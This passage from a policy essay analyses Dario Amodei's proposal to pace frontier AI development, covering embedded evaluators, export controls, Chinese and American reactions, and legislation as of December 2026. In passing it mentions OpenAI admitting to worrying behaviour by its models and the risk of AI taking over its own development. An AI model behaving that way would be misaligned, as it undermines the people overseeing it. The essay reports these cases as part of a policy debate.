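Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, offers a different defence of the slowdown. He thinks that America's advantage in AI compute, about nine times as much as China has, matters more than a lead of a few months in research. As AI improves, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more AI workers throughout the economy, and in the military if it needs to, so a slowdown might do the United States little harm. This argument depends on keeping the compute advantage, though, and Parrack considers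 what would happen if export controls failed. The argument therefore supports slowing down much more strongly than it supports giving up the controls.

Other American critics objected to Amodei's role. Shultz welcomed the evaluators but thought the founder of a technology company should not recommend foreign policy, especially one that inflames relations with the country America most needs to work with on safety. He also disputed Amodei's statement that American companies are "carefully preventing" the risks that Chinese projects would run. That same week, OpenAI had admitted to six more examples of worrying behaviour by its models. Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack in the same essay is also hard to reconcile with his statement.

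Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, took Amodei's concern seriously but did not think the industry could restrain itself. He noted that Amodei was worried enough to ask for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He also objected to the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bankers listen to those supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR can't fine Anthropic.

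### What Beijing could have found reassuring

The evaluators are the most credible part of the plan, because Anthropic accepted them immediately and their findings could embarrass the company. If they report incidents honestly, Chinese researchers might learn about dangerous behaviour before it appears in their own models. But METR is American, and an evaluator working inside Anthropic cannot find out what the Pentagon plans to do with Claude.

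The slowdown itself could have reassured Beijing more. A company that wanted to dominate China would be reluctant to give up months of progress, and a slower American advance would reduce the shift in power that China has reason to fear. The ceiling removes much of this reassurance, because Beijing can see from it that the United States would never slow down enough to lose first place, and the aim of widening the lead removes most of the rest.

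A speed limit that applied to both countries would be better still in principle, because neither could race ahead while the agreement held. But *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China, then trade that threat for a deal that binds both sides. Amodei's controls could provide the same leverage only if he were willing to trade them.

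Amodei needed the Chinese government's agreement, and his tone did not help either. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he agreed with Bessent, the treasury secretary, about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead. In a later interview with CBS News, he said the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI for biological weapons, because "even the Chinese don't want that". Shultz asked what he meant by "even".

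### Disbelief, tactics or a fair reading

The Chinese replies show some disbelief, mostly about Amodei's motives. Xiao and Liu both attributed the essay largely to what Anthropic stood to gain, much as Chinese analysts had done with the company's earlier warnings.

There are also signs that China's rejection was partly tactical. Shortly before the foreign ministry spoke of fearmongering, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", and he may have been thinking mainly of threats to the party, but the leadership evidently did not regard all talk of danger from AI as an American invention. Xi was also due to meet Trump in Washington ten days after Guo's remarks, so Beijing had little to gain from praising a plan by an American hawk. Leicht and Singer likewise think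 the rejection probably reflects geopolitics and could change if Chinese companies found evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

But the hostility can be explained without disbelief or tactics. Amodei wrote openly that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen America's lead, and Xiang objected because he took Amodei at his word. A Chinese reader could accept that Amodei was sincere about the dangers of AI and about slowing down, and still conclude that the plan was bad for China.

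Dropping the China measures from this essay would probably not have changed many minds in Beijing. Anthropic's June report was mainly about the option of a joint pause, and the analysts at Fudan University still suspected that it was an attempt at containment and a marketing campaign. By September Amodei had been arguing for a lead over China for two years, and Chinese readers would not have forgotten that because of one essay.

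### Whether Americans would have backed restraint alone

Unlike some other parts of the plan, embedded evaluators did not depend on the China measures. Evaluators don't slow a company down much, so they give China no obvious advantage. Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, and Shultz welcomed them while attacking almost everything Amodei wrote about China.

Winning support for a real slowdown is much harder. If Amodei had proposed one without export controls, Leavy's charge would have been stronger, and few members of Congress would have wanted to answer it during an election campaign. Voters may also forgive a hawk more readily than a dove for taking a risk with China, as Mattes and Weeks found with presidents. The China measures therefore probably made the slowdown more acceptable to some Americans.

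Trump, whose support mattered most, dismissed the slowdown within a day, although the plan would have kept America ahead and was consistent with his own treasury secretary's view that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But on 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

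So Amodei weakened his case in Beijing for political cover that did not get him the slowdown in Washington. He might have done better with a version between the two extremes, which kept the existing controls to protect the lead during a slowdown but left out the promise to widen it. He could also have offered to support relaxing particular controls if China accepted and verified the same speed limit. Hawks would have disliked the offer, but it would have answered Xiang's complaint, and they would have given up nothing until China had agreed to slow down.

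### The plan in December 2026

The first step has made the most progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also thought the White House accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, but the commitments were voluntary when the companies signed.

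Industry leaders have voiced support for the second step, but there is still no binding limit on the industry's pace. In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely, and measures to pace frontier development more generally. Anthropic has taken what he calls first steps towards following this framework voluntarily.

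He also wants the law to let states set stricter rules in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Both positions could cost Anthropic money, so they are better evidence that he means what he says about safety than anything in the September essay's account of China.

On the third step, the two governments have their new channel for AI incidents, but no joint testing and no speed limit. Amodei described this step a little more mildly in November than in September. He wrote of pursuing coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which could mean keeping the lead as it is, though he also wanted new legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Congress for three bills: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which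 would require checks on where exported chips end up. As of 2 December, these were still only requests.

The Commerce Department's November rule on foreign data centres tightened one of the controls Amodei wanted. Chinese companies will notice the rule when they try to rent chips, but nobody has yet given Beijing a way to check whether American companies have slowed down.
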